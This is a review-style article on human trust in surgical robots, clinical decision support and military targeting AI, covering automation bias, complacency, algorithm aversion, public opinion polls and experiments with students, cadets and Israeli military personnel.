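# Trust in surgical robots, military AI and other life-or-death machines: over-reliance, failure and recourse

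## What it means to trust a machine too much or too little

Researchers in psychology, engineering, medicine, military studies and law examine trust in life-or-death machines. They study people who make decisions that can kill with a machine's help, such as a surgeon operating with a robot, a radiologist reading a scan on which software has already marked a shadow, an officer with a computer-ranked list of targets, or a driver whose car steers itself. These people sometimes accept a machine's mistake that they could have caught, and sometimes overrule the machine when it is right. Researchers want to know when each happens, and whether long use of the machine weakens the skills people would need to work without it. Lawyers and philosophers ask who should answer for the harm when something fails.

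What a person trusts a machine to do depends on how they divide the work. Most surgical robots in hospitals are teleoperated, which means they move only as a person moves them. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified picture from a camera inside the patient and works a pair of hand controls, while small instruments at the operating table repeat the movements. The robot gives no advice on where to cut, so trusting it means trusting that the picture is accurate, that the instruments will follow the surgeon's hands and that nothing will break during the operation.

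A decision-support system recommends or ranks options, and a person formally decides. Hospitals use such software to flag possible tumours, and armed forces use it to pick out vehicles in aerial images. The person has to accept or reject the system's answer, and can often look at the same scan or image and form their own view. Other machines act by themselves while a person supervises, such as an aircraft's autopilot or driving automation that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. These machines carry on unless the supervisor intervenes, so a lapse of attention has the same effect as consent.

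A product's label does not determine whether it supports human decisions or replaces them in a hospital or an army. Saadeh, Janhonen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Automation complacency* that clinical decision support becomes "decision substitution" when no clinician could assess the factors behind a recommendation in a reasonable time. A vendor may sell a tool as support while staff under pressure use it as a replacement. The clinician still signs off, so somebody would have to observe the working day, rather than read the manual, to find out whether the clinician still decides.

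### Trust and reliance

Researchers distinguish between trusting a machine and relying on it, though everyday speech rarely does. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as switching on the autopilot or changing a diagnosis to match the software's. The review borrows a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a machine but lack the time to engage it, or distrust it but leave it running because three other tasks are waiting.

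People who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies that measured both and found a low average correlation. When experimenters made a machine more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that the stated trust of 17 military aviators did not predict how they used automation in a simulator. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result fits the larger review. A survey in which doctors say they distrust diagnostic software is therefore weak evidence of how they use it in practice.

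On nearly every account, the aim is calibrated trust, which for Lee and See means trust that matches what the machine can do. Reliance should then rise and fall with the machine's accuracy in the case at hand. Lee and See also call for resolution, meaning that large differences in a machine's capability should produce large differences in trust, and specificity, meaning that trust should attach to a particular function or situation. If a program reads adult chest X-rays very well and children's badly, a radiologist whose trust always matches its average performance will rely on it too little for adults and too much for children. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. After reviewing 45 medical studies, they concluded that research should aim at appropriate trust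 and stop treating more trust as the goal.

### How the idea of automation bias arose

The terms for trusting a machine too much or too little come largely from aviation. By the 1990s airlines and safety agencies had pushed hard to automate cockpits, because human error caused so many accidents. Flight computers calculated fuel-efficient routes, navigated and diagnosed faults. In a 1997 paper, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on such automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Around the same time, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka were working with NASA to investigate a suspicion that the computers prevented some human errors but introduced new ones.

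Automation bias is giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants instead of checking for oneself. *Automation bias*, a study of pilots in computerised cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, described the phenomenon as "recently documented". It leads to commission errors, in which someone acts on a machine's wrong advice, and omission errors, in which someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

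*Automation*, Skitka's final report on her work for NASA's Ames Research Center, describes an early experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task, tracking a target while monitoring gauges and a map. Some had an automated aid that prompted them when they needed to respond. On six occasions, the aid gave no prompt although a response was due. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not.

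In that experiment, students with the aid did better overall than those without it, with about 89% of responses correct against 84%, so a machine can mislead its users and still help them on balance. The students estimated that the aid was right about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. They trusted it less than it deserved but still relied on it when they should not have, which would be hard to describe without separate words for trust and reliance.

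Complacency, which is closely related to automation bias, means monitoring a machine less carefully because one assumes it is working. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Researchers use the two terms somewhat differently. Mosier and Skitka counted omission errors as automation bias, whereas Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. Parasuraman and Manzey regard the two as overlapping, with attention central to both, which seems the safer reading.

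Algorithm aversion is the opposite failing, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is at least as good as their own judgement. Lee and See cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit.

### Four outcomes, and what they leave out

When a machine gives advice and a person answers it, there are four possible results.

| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
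|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct use | Under-reliance (algorithm aversion, if the machine is at least as accurate as the person) |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance (commission error) | Correct rejection |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Other papers use different labels for the same two errors. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) calls them "detrimental adherence" and "detrimental overriding". *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), an experiment with officer cadets, codes them as automation bias and algorithm aversion.

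The table has no place for omission errors, since in those cases the machine gives no advice to follow or reject. It is also hard to interpret unless the researcher knows what the person thought beforehand, because someone who agrees with a correct machine may have relied on it or worked out the answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts only cases in which the person answered first and either the person or the machine was right, but not both. Even then, the researcher can't tell why the person followed or rejected the machine's answer. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin concede that in their own design, a person who sticks to a wrong answer may distrust the machine or may just feel sure of the answer.

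A more serious problem is that a sound decision can still lead to a bad outcome. Someone who relies on a very accurate machine will occasionally follow it into an error, and the table counts this as over-reliance even though relying on it was a sound policy. Judging whether the person relied on the machine too much requires knowing how much reliance was justified.

### When person and machine disagree

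With two possible answers, a little arithmetic supplies this. Let an officer have to say whether an aircraft is military or civilian. The officer is right with probability p and the machine with probability r, and for the moment their errors are independent, so that a case which fools one is no more likely than any other to fool the other. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The chance that the officer is right and the machine wrong is p(1 − r). The chance that the machine is right and the officer wrong is (1 − p)r. The officer's chance of being right, given that they disagree, is the first as a share of both:

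p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r)

If an officer is right 72% of the time and a machine 90% of the time, then in 1,000 cases only the officer is right in 72 and only the machine is right in 252. They disagree in 324 cases, and the officer is right in 22% of those. If the machine is right half the time, the figures are 360 and 140, and the officer is right in 72% of disagreements. This matches the officer's overall accuracy because a machine no better than a coin toss provides no information. If the two are equally accurate, each is equally likely to be right when they disagree.

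If the officer has nothing else to go on and both mistakes are equally bad, the best policy with the 90% machine is to defer to it every time. An observer using the four-cell table would then record 72 instances of over-reliance in every 1,000 cases, though none of them would be evidence of bias. The officer would also have added nothing, since every final answer would be the machine's. To do better than 90%, the officer must pick out some of those 72 cases from the 324 by spotting signs that the machine handles that kind of case badly.

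Real cases differ from the formula in two important ways. First, errors are often not independent, because the same blurred image misleads both the officer and the machine. Suppose both are wrong in 60 cases out of 1,000, instead of the 28 expected if their errors were independent. The officer is then right in only 15% of disagreements, and an answer they share is right 92% of the time instead of 96%. Second, base rates affect how likely each answer is to be right. If nine aircraft in ten are civilian, and each party's accuracy is the same for both types, an officer who reads an aircraft as civilian when the machine classifies it as military has a 72% chance of being right, not 22%. The rarity of military aircraft exactly cancels the machine's 90% accuracy. People tend to neglect base rates, and anyone who relies only on the machine's headline accuracy will make that mistake.

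The right choice depends on how much harm each possible error would do, as well as on the probabilities. In the earlier example with equal numbers of military and civilian aircraft, when the officer identifies an aircraft as civilian and the machine identifies it as military, the odds are 3.5 to 1 that the machine is right. The officer should still hold fire if shooting down an airliner is more than 3.5 times as bad as letting a military aircraft pass. When a doctor sees nothing on a scan but software marks a tumour, ignoring the machine is usually the more harmful error. A needless second scan does little harm and a missed cancer may be fatal, so the doctor can be right to act on the software's output even if the software is less accurate than the doctor.

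Some researchers hold that following wrong advice is generally worse than rejecting correct advice. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of Indian community health workers, argues that a worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. This reasoning holds where ordinary care is decent and there is time to return to it, but not for a driver who overrides emergency braking that was about to prevent a collision.

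### Supervising a machine that is nearly always right

A supervisor can make a machine's results worse by overriding correct outputs. Suppose a machine is right 95% of the time and its supervisor corrects half of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the machine makes 50 mistakes and the supervisor corrects 25. If the supervisor also wrongly overrides 2% of the 950 correct outputs, 19 good results turn bad. Together they are right in 956 cases, or 95.6%, slightly better than the machine alone. If the supervisor wrongly overrides 3%, the loss is 28.5 cases and their accuracy falls to 94.65%, below the machine's own 95%.

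The break-even point is about 2.6%, and it shrinks as machines improve. If a machine is right 99% of the time and a supervisor catches half its errors, the supervisor lowers overall accuracy by overturning more than about one correct output in 200. Accuracy is not the only consideration, since a supervisor who prevents 25 deaths but causes 28 short delays is well worth having. Still, the record suggests that putting a person in charge of a good machine often fails to improve the result. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The pair may still have beaten the unaided person, but the comparison with the better of the two is the one that matters when deciding whether to add a supervisor.

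There are also good reasons to expect supervisors to catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, whereas the example assumes the share stays at half. If a machine errs once in 1,000 cases, and its supervisor catches half the errors and wrongly doubts 2% of correct outputs, then over 10,000 cases the supervisor will have 5 justified doubts and about 200 unjustified ones. The supervisor reasonably learns to distrust the feeling that something is wrong. Each check takes effort, nearly every check finds nothing, and other work is waiting. The supervisor also gets little practice at recognising failures, because they are so rare.

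People tend to over-rely on highly reliable machines. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a constantly accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, though newer work with cadets suggests that military education may help.

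A more reliable machine is still preferable. The 95% machine with its attentive supervisor lets through 25 errors in 1,000, while a 99% machine lets through 10 even if the supervisor catches none of its errors. But Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that automation bias erodes a user's ability to control an AI system meaningfully. A rule that a person must approve every output offers the least protection where the machine's record has made people most confident in it, so the few failures that remain are likely to reach the patient or the road.

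### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers study these questions in several ways, each of which can answer only some of them. In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and decide when the machine will err, so they can fill in all four cells of the table and identify causes. But 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and participants' decisions seldom put a life at risk. Studies of practice follow working doctors or pilots with real stakes, though the right answer is often uncertain and the people who use a machine may differ from those who do not. Adverse event reports, which notify a regulator that a device was involved in a death, injury or malfunction, reveal ways in which devices fail. They do not prove that the device was the cause, and they cannot be used to calculate a failure rate without a count of the operations that went well.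 Accident investigators can reconstruct minute by minute what a crew saw and did, but they work on disasters, so their files omit the errors that a supervisor caught in time. Ethicists can work out what would make it fair to blame someone, but argument alone cannot establish how often people over-rely on machines. Court records show which claims succeeded and under what rule, but omit most of the cases that were settled in private. Records from wars are the least complete, because much of the evidence stays secret and the people who release the rest usually favor one side.

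## Surveys and experiments with the general public

In polls about machines that operate on patients or fire weapons, most people say they want a person to make the final decision. But in experiments that put members of the public in that role, participants were more willing to defer to the machine than the polls would suggest.

### What people say about surgery and weapons

In December 2022 the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults whether they would want an AI-driven robot used in their own surgery. Becker's ASC reported in *59% of Americans don't want AI robots used during surgery* that 59% would not and 40% would. Among men, 47% would want one, compared with 33% of women.

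In *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery* (2025), Shen, Xie and colleagues asked 1,221 Americans about three kinds of robot separately. The first moves only under the surgeon's control, the second also guides the surgeon using the patient's data, and the third "operates and performs tasks on its own, without direct interaction with the surgeon". Respondents viewed the first two more favourably than the third. The answers date from October 2020 and came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Shen and colleagues attribute the preference to worries about safety and reliability. This is plausible but poorly supported, because they measured each worry with several questions and the answers hardly agreed with one another.

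Many people also misunderstand how surgical robots work. Shen and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 21% of 747 respondents believed that the ordinary surgeon-controlled robot acts by itself during an operation. Someone who refuses "robotic surgery" may be refusing an autonomous machine that no hospital offers. *Knowledge and Attitude of Lay People and Healthcare Professionals Towards Robotic Surgery* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that people who knew more about robotic surgery viewed it more favourably (a correlation of 0.46) and that willingness to undergo it fell with age (−0.43). Shen and colleagues found no link with age, but their respondents averaged 38 and came from an online marketplace, which attracts few old people.

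The newest medical survey, commissioned by Ohio State University's medical centre, covers AI in care generally. Of 1,007 adults polled in January 2026, 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. Over the same period, more Americans used AI for medical decisions, according to Becker's *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* (2026). Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports rising use and worsening opinion of AI across American life.

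Answers about weapons are more lopsided. In March 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked 2,200 Americans whether military policy should require a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system can kill a target. Some 53% answered "yes, definitely" and 20% "yes, probably", while 13% said no and the rest were unsure. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports a February poll by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, which used stronger wording. In that poll, 79% agreed that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, and 75% thought AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight.

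Opinion is less settled on whether to build such weapons. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons for conflicts with other countries and 39% were in favour, according to Axios in *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). Views shifted when the question supposed that a rival country was developing them. People who object to a weapon in the abstract may accept it if their country would otherwise be the only side without one.

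Requiring a person to approve every strike protects people on the ground only if that person can tell a good recommendation from a bad one. These questions don't measure that ability, which only an experiment can test.

### Following a machine against the evidence

The classic experiment is the flight simulation with 80 students described earlier, which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999 as *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* On average, students with the automated aid obeyed about two-thirds of its six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter obeyed all six, and only one student obeyed none.

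This is a clear case of automation bias because the students could have checked the aid against the gauges and map, which were on the same screen and which they knew to be reliable. Checking took effort, though, because a continuous joystick task needed most of their attention. The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events that called for a response, so a student who always followed it would have got 88 right. Students with the aid averaged 88.67, so they added almost nothing to its accuracy.

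In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka compared 48 people working alone with 48 pairs in which a co-pilot shared responsibility for watching the instruments. The pairs missed as many events and followed as many wrong instructions as the people working alone. The co-pilots also had to do arithmetic problems, so a second person with no other task might still help, but few workplaces employ such a person.

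In 2016 Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology tested people's trust in robots in a real building instead of on a computer. *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes how 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a machine labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, to a meeting room, where they filled in a survey. For some volunteers the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others it stopped moving, and an experimenter announced that it had broken down. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off the alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the doorway they had come in through, which was marked with exit signs.

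Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 volunteers went where the robot pointed, two stood beside it waiting for more instructions, and three left by the marked exit. According to Georgia Tech, volunteers questioned the robot only when it also made obvious errors during the emergency, and even then some followed it towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

Following the robot towards the dark room is hard to defend, but the rest of the volunteers' behaviour is more open to argument than it appears from the headline number. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room may still have the right fire exit programmed into it, and volunteers who didn't know the building couldn't tell that this one did not. Going back the way they came also meant walking into smoke. They may also have reasoned that a university was unlikely to let its robot lead them into a real fire, and the experiment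 could not rule this out.

The same group had found the opposite in a computer game. In Robinette, Wagner and Howard's *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2015), paid online participants had to escape from two virtual mazes against the clock and could choose a robot guide each time. After a robot guided them badly in the first maze, about half said they trusted it less. These players chose calmly, before setting off, whether to take the guide, while the volunteers in the smoky hallway had a robot in front of them and an alarm ringing. The researchers suspect that the hallway robot became an authority figure, but the two experiments differ in so many other ways that this remains a guess.

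### Random advice on simulated drone strikes

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to make life-or-death decisions with recommendations from an AI that had no information about the right answer. Each participant controlled a simulated armed drone over 12 destinations. At each one, eight grey aerial photographs of buildings flashed past for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with a tick for "enemy" and four with a tilde for "civilian ally". One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall the symbol and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

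A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and it turned towards the screen as if watching. It did not actually process the images, and it agreed with the participant on half the trials and disagreed on the other half, regardless of who was right. The participant then identified the target and rated their confidence again, heard the robot's reaction, and chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct. Beforehand, the researchers had shown them pictures of children and of the aftermath of a drone strike, and asked them to treat the task as seriously as possible.

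The first experiment used 135 students, mostly women, at the University of California, Merced. The second used 423 people recruited online from across the United States, with an average age of 42.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before hearing the robot | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Reversed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
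| Reversed the decision to kill or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

A robot with no information reduced the students' accuracy from fairly good to barely better than chance, and the online group's to below chance. When the robot agreed with people, their confidence rose by about 16 points, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

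Human likeness mattered much less than Holbrook and colleagues had expected. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a wall. The second experiment compared three machines on a screen. Participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, 68.9% when a talking box with cameras did, and 65.1% when the same box only displayed its answer as text, as most real software does. The differences are statistically detectable but small, and they suggest that talking has more influence than a humanlike face.

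Holbrook and colleagues call this a strong propensity to overtrust. By one standard it was, because people gave a great deal of weight to random advice, which deserves none. But they did not know the advice was random, so they were not necessarily unreasonable.

By the disagreement formula given earlier, a person choosing between two equally likely answers should switch whenever the adviser is more likely to be right than they are. Participants in the second experiment did think the robot was better at the task, rating its ability 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own 2.85. Anyone who consistently acted on that view would have switched nearly every time, except on trials where they felt unusually sure. People did hold out on those trials. In the first experiment, participants who kept their answer had an average initial confidence of 66, against 49 for those who switched. The ability ratings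 came after the task, so some people may have been justifying what they had already done, but the confidence ratings came before the advice and their pattern looks sensible.

The robot's disagreements gave participants only weak evidence that it was useless, though Holbrook and colleagues suggest that a partner who disagrees half the time might have aroused suspicion. A person who is right 72% of the time should expect a 90% accurate robot to disagree on about 4 trials in 12, and by chance it would disagree on 6 or more in about one run in six. But participants' average initial confidence was only about 55. If that meant a 55% chance of being right, they should have expected an excellent robot to disagree on between 5 and 6 trials in 12, while a random one would disagree on 6 on average. People who think they are close to guessing cannot tell an excellent adviser from a worthless one by counting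 disagreements. The robot had also agreed with every participant's answer in the practice round, which can only have made it seem more reliable.

The experiment shows how much people trust a machine with no track record on the basis of an introduction alone, which is worrying for anyone buying targeting software. Unlike Skitka's experiment, it does not show people ignoring evidence in front of them, because participants could no longer see the photograph with its symbol and so could not check the machine's advice. It is also unclear how much of this trust was specific to machines, since there was no human adviser for comparison and unsure people often defer to one another.

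Following the robot on the decision to fire is harder to excuse than following it on the identification. Students who switched their identification were no more confident afterward, staying at about 48 out of 100, yet their missile decisions mostly followed the robot too. An unsure person would ordinarily hold fire, but the researchers had told participants that any enemy they spared would go on to kill civilians. Participants were still more reluctant to change "ally" to "enemy" than the reverse, so the robot could more easily talk them out of a strike than into one.

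Holbrook and colleagues state that the task bears no resemblance to real military procedure. In UC Merced's *People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024), Holbrook recommends a consistent application of doubt. That would have helped these participants, but it would do harm with a machine that is right nine times in ten, and a person who has no record of a machine's performance cannot know whether it is that reliable.

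### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023, published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn added the missing human adviser and surveyed a far broader sample, with about 1,000 adults each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples represented only city dwellers. Respondents decided whether an aeroplane belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds in which the aeroplane's features were partly or wholly obscured and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look.

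After each answer, most respondents received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still in testing. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so the adviser described as well tested was no more accurate than the other.

Respondents changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. This counts every such round, including those in which the adviser agreed and there was no reason to change. Counted the same way, Holbrook's participants switched on about 30% of trials in the first experiment and 35% in the second, which is much closer to 23% than the figures Holbrook gives.

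When the adviser was described as extensively tested, people switched their answers most often on the advice of the human analyst. When it was described as still in testing, they switched more often on the advice of the algorithm. The description itself raised the rate of switching by less than two percentage points. People who had got every practice round wrong switched on the algorithm's advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right.

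The paper takes its title from a result about knowledge of AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, familiarity and practical experience into an index, and estimated how likely people at each level were to switch after advice from the algorithm. The probability was 20% at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They liken this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. On their account, people who know nothing about AI distrust it, those who know a little trust it too much, and those who know a lot come closer to the right level of trust.

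The curve is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. Horowitz and Kahn measured how often people switched, regardless of whether the advice was right. The fall from 25% to 16% could therefore mean that people rejected more bad advice or more good advice. The high end of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that reached 0.86, and only 25 of the 9,016 answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

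Horowitz and Kahn give better evidence in the paper's appendix, where they separate switches that corrected a mistake from switches that introduced one. Among people with little confidence in their own ability at the task, corrections made up about half of these switches at low levels of AI knowledge and nearly 70% at high levels. Those who knew more about AI were better calibrated, in that they chose better moments to defer to it. But these groups differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot show that teaching someone about AI would have the same effect.

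Kahn and colleagues repeated the task in May 2025 with cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original nine-country sample, so the rerun did not test the curve on a new sample of the public.

### Why stated trust predicts behaviour poorly

People do not always respond to automated warnings the way they say they should. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the airline pilots beforehand that five other indicators would show a real fire, but virtually all the pilots shut the engine down. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer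 to leave the engine running. Like this questionnaire, polls about human control of weapons record the rules people state, which they may not follow in practice.

Stated trust tracks behaviour when the question is narrow enough. In the virtual mazes, Robinette and colleagues asked people right after a choice whether they had trusted the robot in making it, and the answers correlated closely with the choices (0.745). Some of that correlation is probably due to people simply restating their decision. But the question was at least about one robot, one task and one moment, whereas pollsters ask about a whole class of machines.

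Behaviour also depends on things that a question about trust does not measure, such as how people judge their own ability and who seems to be in charge. In Holbrook's second experiment, the gap between how people rated the robot's ability and how they rated their own predicted who would give way. Skitka found that students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map were much more likely to follow its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Even with many such measures, prediction is poor. Horowitz and Kahn's models included knowledge of AI, attitudes to it, practice scores, age, sex, education and the difficulty of the task, and accounted for no more than about 1% of the variation in whether a person switched in a given round.

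Trust also changes quickly once someone starts to use a machine, and most people who answer polls have never used the machines they are asked about. Ullrich, Butz and Diefenbach, in *The Development of Overtrust* (2021), asked 110 people to imagine a four-week safari during which a robot at home fed their cat. Each day they could either go out to see the animals or drive to a village to check that the cat had eaten. As the robot kept feeding the cat successfully, people trusted it more and checked less. Watching a demonstration or reading other owners' reports had little lasting effect compared with their own experience. In the fourth week the robot failed three days in a row, and the cat died if its owner had stopped checking.

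## Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Few of the volunteers in those experiments will ever have to decide whether to kill someone. Military personnel train for such decisions, but many legal scholars expect them to defer to software too. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common view that targeting software assists human judgement without influencing it. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, objects that writers on law and ethics often assume, without experimental evidence, that officers will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations. Three recent experiments with military personnel tested for such deference and found little.

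### West Point cadets and young civilians

Kahn and colleagues tested 236 West Point cadets on the aircraft task from the nine-country survey and compared them with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university. The researchers measured automation bias using only the algorithm's advice in the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aeroplane's wings and tail to identify it from a guide.

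| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected correct advice, as a share of all rounds counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The second and third rows give percentages of all rounds counted, whether the algorithm was right or wrong. Cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 rounds and civilians in 143 of 1,592. Because the algorithm was wrong only about half the time, these percentages understate how often people followed its advice when it was wrong. The last row comes from a statistical model that includes only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it.

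Kahn and colleagues say they counted only rounds in which the algorithm contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals of 1,592 for the civilians and 516 for the cadets look too large for that. Four of the nine possible versions of each round included advice from the algorithm, so over five easier rounds the civilians should have received advice about 1,560 times and the cadets about 524 times. The reported totals are so close to these figures that they probably include rounds in which the algorithm agreed with the participant. If so, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer was counted as rejecting correct advice. That would explain why both groups' figures are near 45%, just under the half of rounds in which the algorithm was right. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to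 accept bad advice, but the 45% figure is poor evidence for this.

The count of people who switched to a wrong answer doesn't have this problem, because nobody can switch to an answer they have already given. But if the totals include agreements, people switched in a larger share of disagreements than the table suggests. Practice scores are a rough guide to how often each group was right at first, and they suggest that cadets switched to wrong advice in about 10% of disagreements and civilians in about 35%. These estimates are probably a little low because the practice rounds had no time limit, but the cadets' advantage looks larger than the published figures imply.

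Cadets also responded to how the researchers described the adviser. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still being tested, while the civilians changed theirs about equally often in both cases. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had heard, but here too the description was unrelated to the accuracy of the advice, so the result does not show that they can tell a true assurance of testing from a false one.

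The cadets were more likely than the civilians to see beneficial uses for AI, and also more likely to think it dangerous. Among civilians, those who believed AI was on balance more accurate than people outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) presents the experiment as proof that training works. Kahn and colleagues suspect that it does, but they did not test this by comparing trained cadets with untrained ones. West Point selects its students, and the participants were the 45% of a course who volunteered for a little extra credit. They were mostly men at an American academy, whereas the civilians were mostly women and came from nine countries.

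The researchers also tested the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because recognising an aeroplane does not depend on knowing about technology. This is fair as far as the task goes, but chatbots came into everyday use in those three years, and some cadets may have learned from them that software can present wrong answers as certain. Knowledge of AI does not explain the cadets' advantage in any simple way. Once the statistical model controlled for each person's group, neither knowledge of AI nor trust in it predicted who would follow wrong advice.

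### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross worked with a much larger group and a more realistic machine. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published online in July by the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, they built a close replica of a decision-support system for military targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed intelligence from either AI or human analysts about simulated targets, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

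Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than from a machine, especially when the strike was likely to harm many civilians. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. According to a reader's summary on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), this happened in the second experiment, where each scenario came with three pieces of source data. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and calls the work a single study with clear limitations. His essay gives the direction of the effects but not their size, so readers can't tell whether the gap is large enough to matter for policy.

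The West Point cadets had shown no such preference for people. They changed their answers in 6.5% of rounds after advice from the algorithm and 6.1% after advice from the human analyst. The two groups may have differed because identifying an aeroplane on a screen is a more neutral task than approving an attack that may kill bystanders. The Israelis had also served in an army whose use of AI was debated worldwide.

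Comparing the machine with human analysts shows whether people defer to machines in particular, which Holbrook's drone experiment could not show. But officers could still be rubber-stamping recommendations from both. If they approved nearly everything from human analysts and slightly less from the machine, the results would show the same kind of gap, even though many bad recommendations from both were getting through.

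*Black Box Warfare* calls the participants' reluctance algorithmic aversion. That label fits only if the machine was at least as accurate as the analysts, which approval rates alone cannot establish. An officer may have good reason to doubt a new system more than a familiar colleague.

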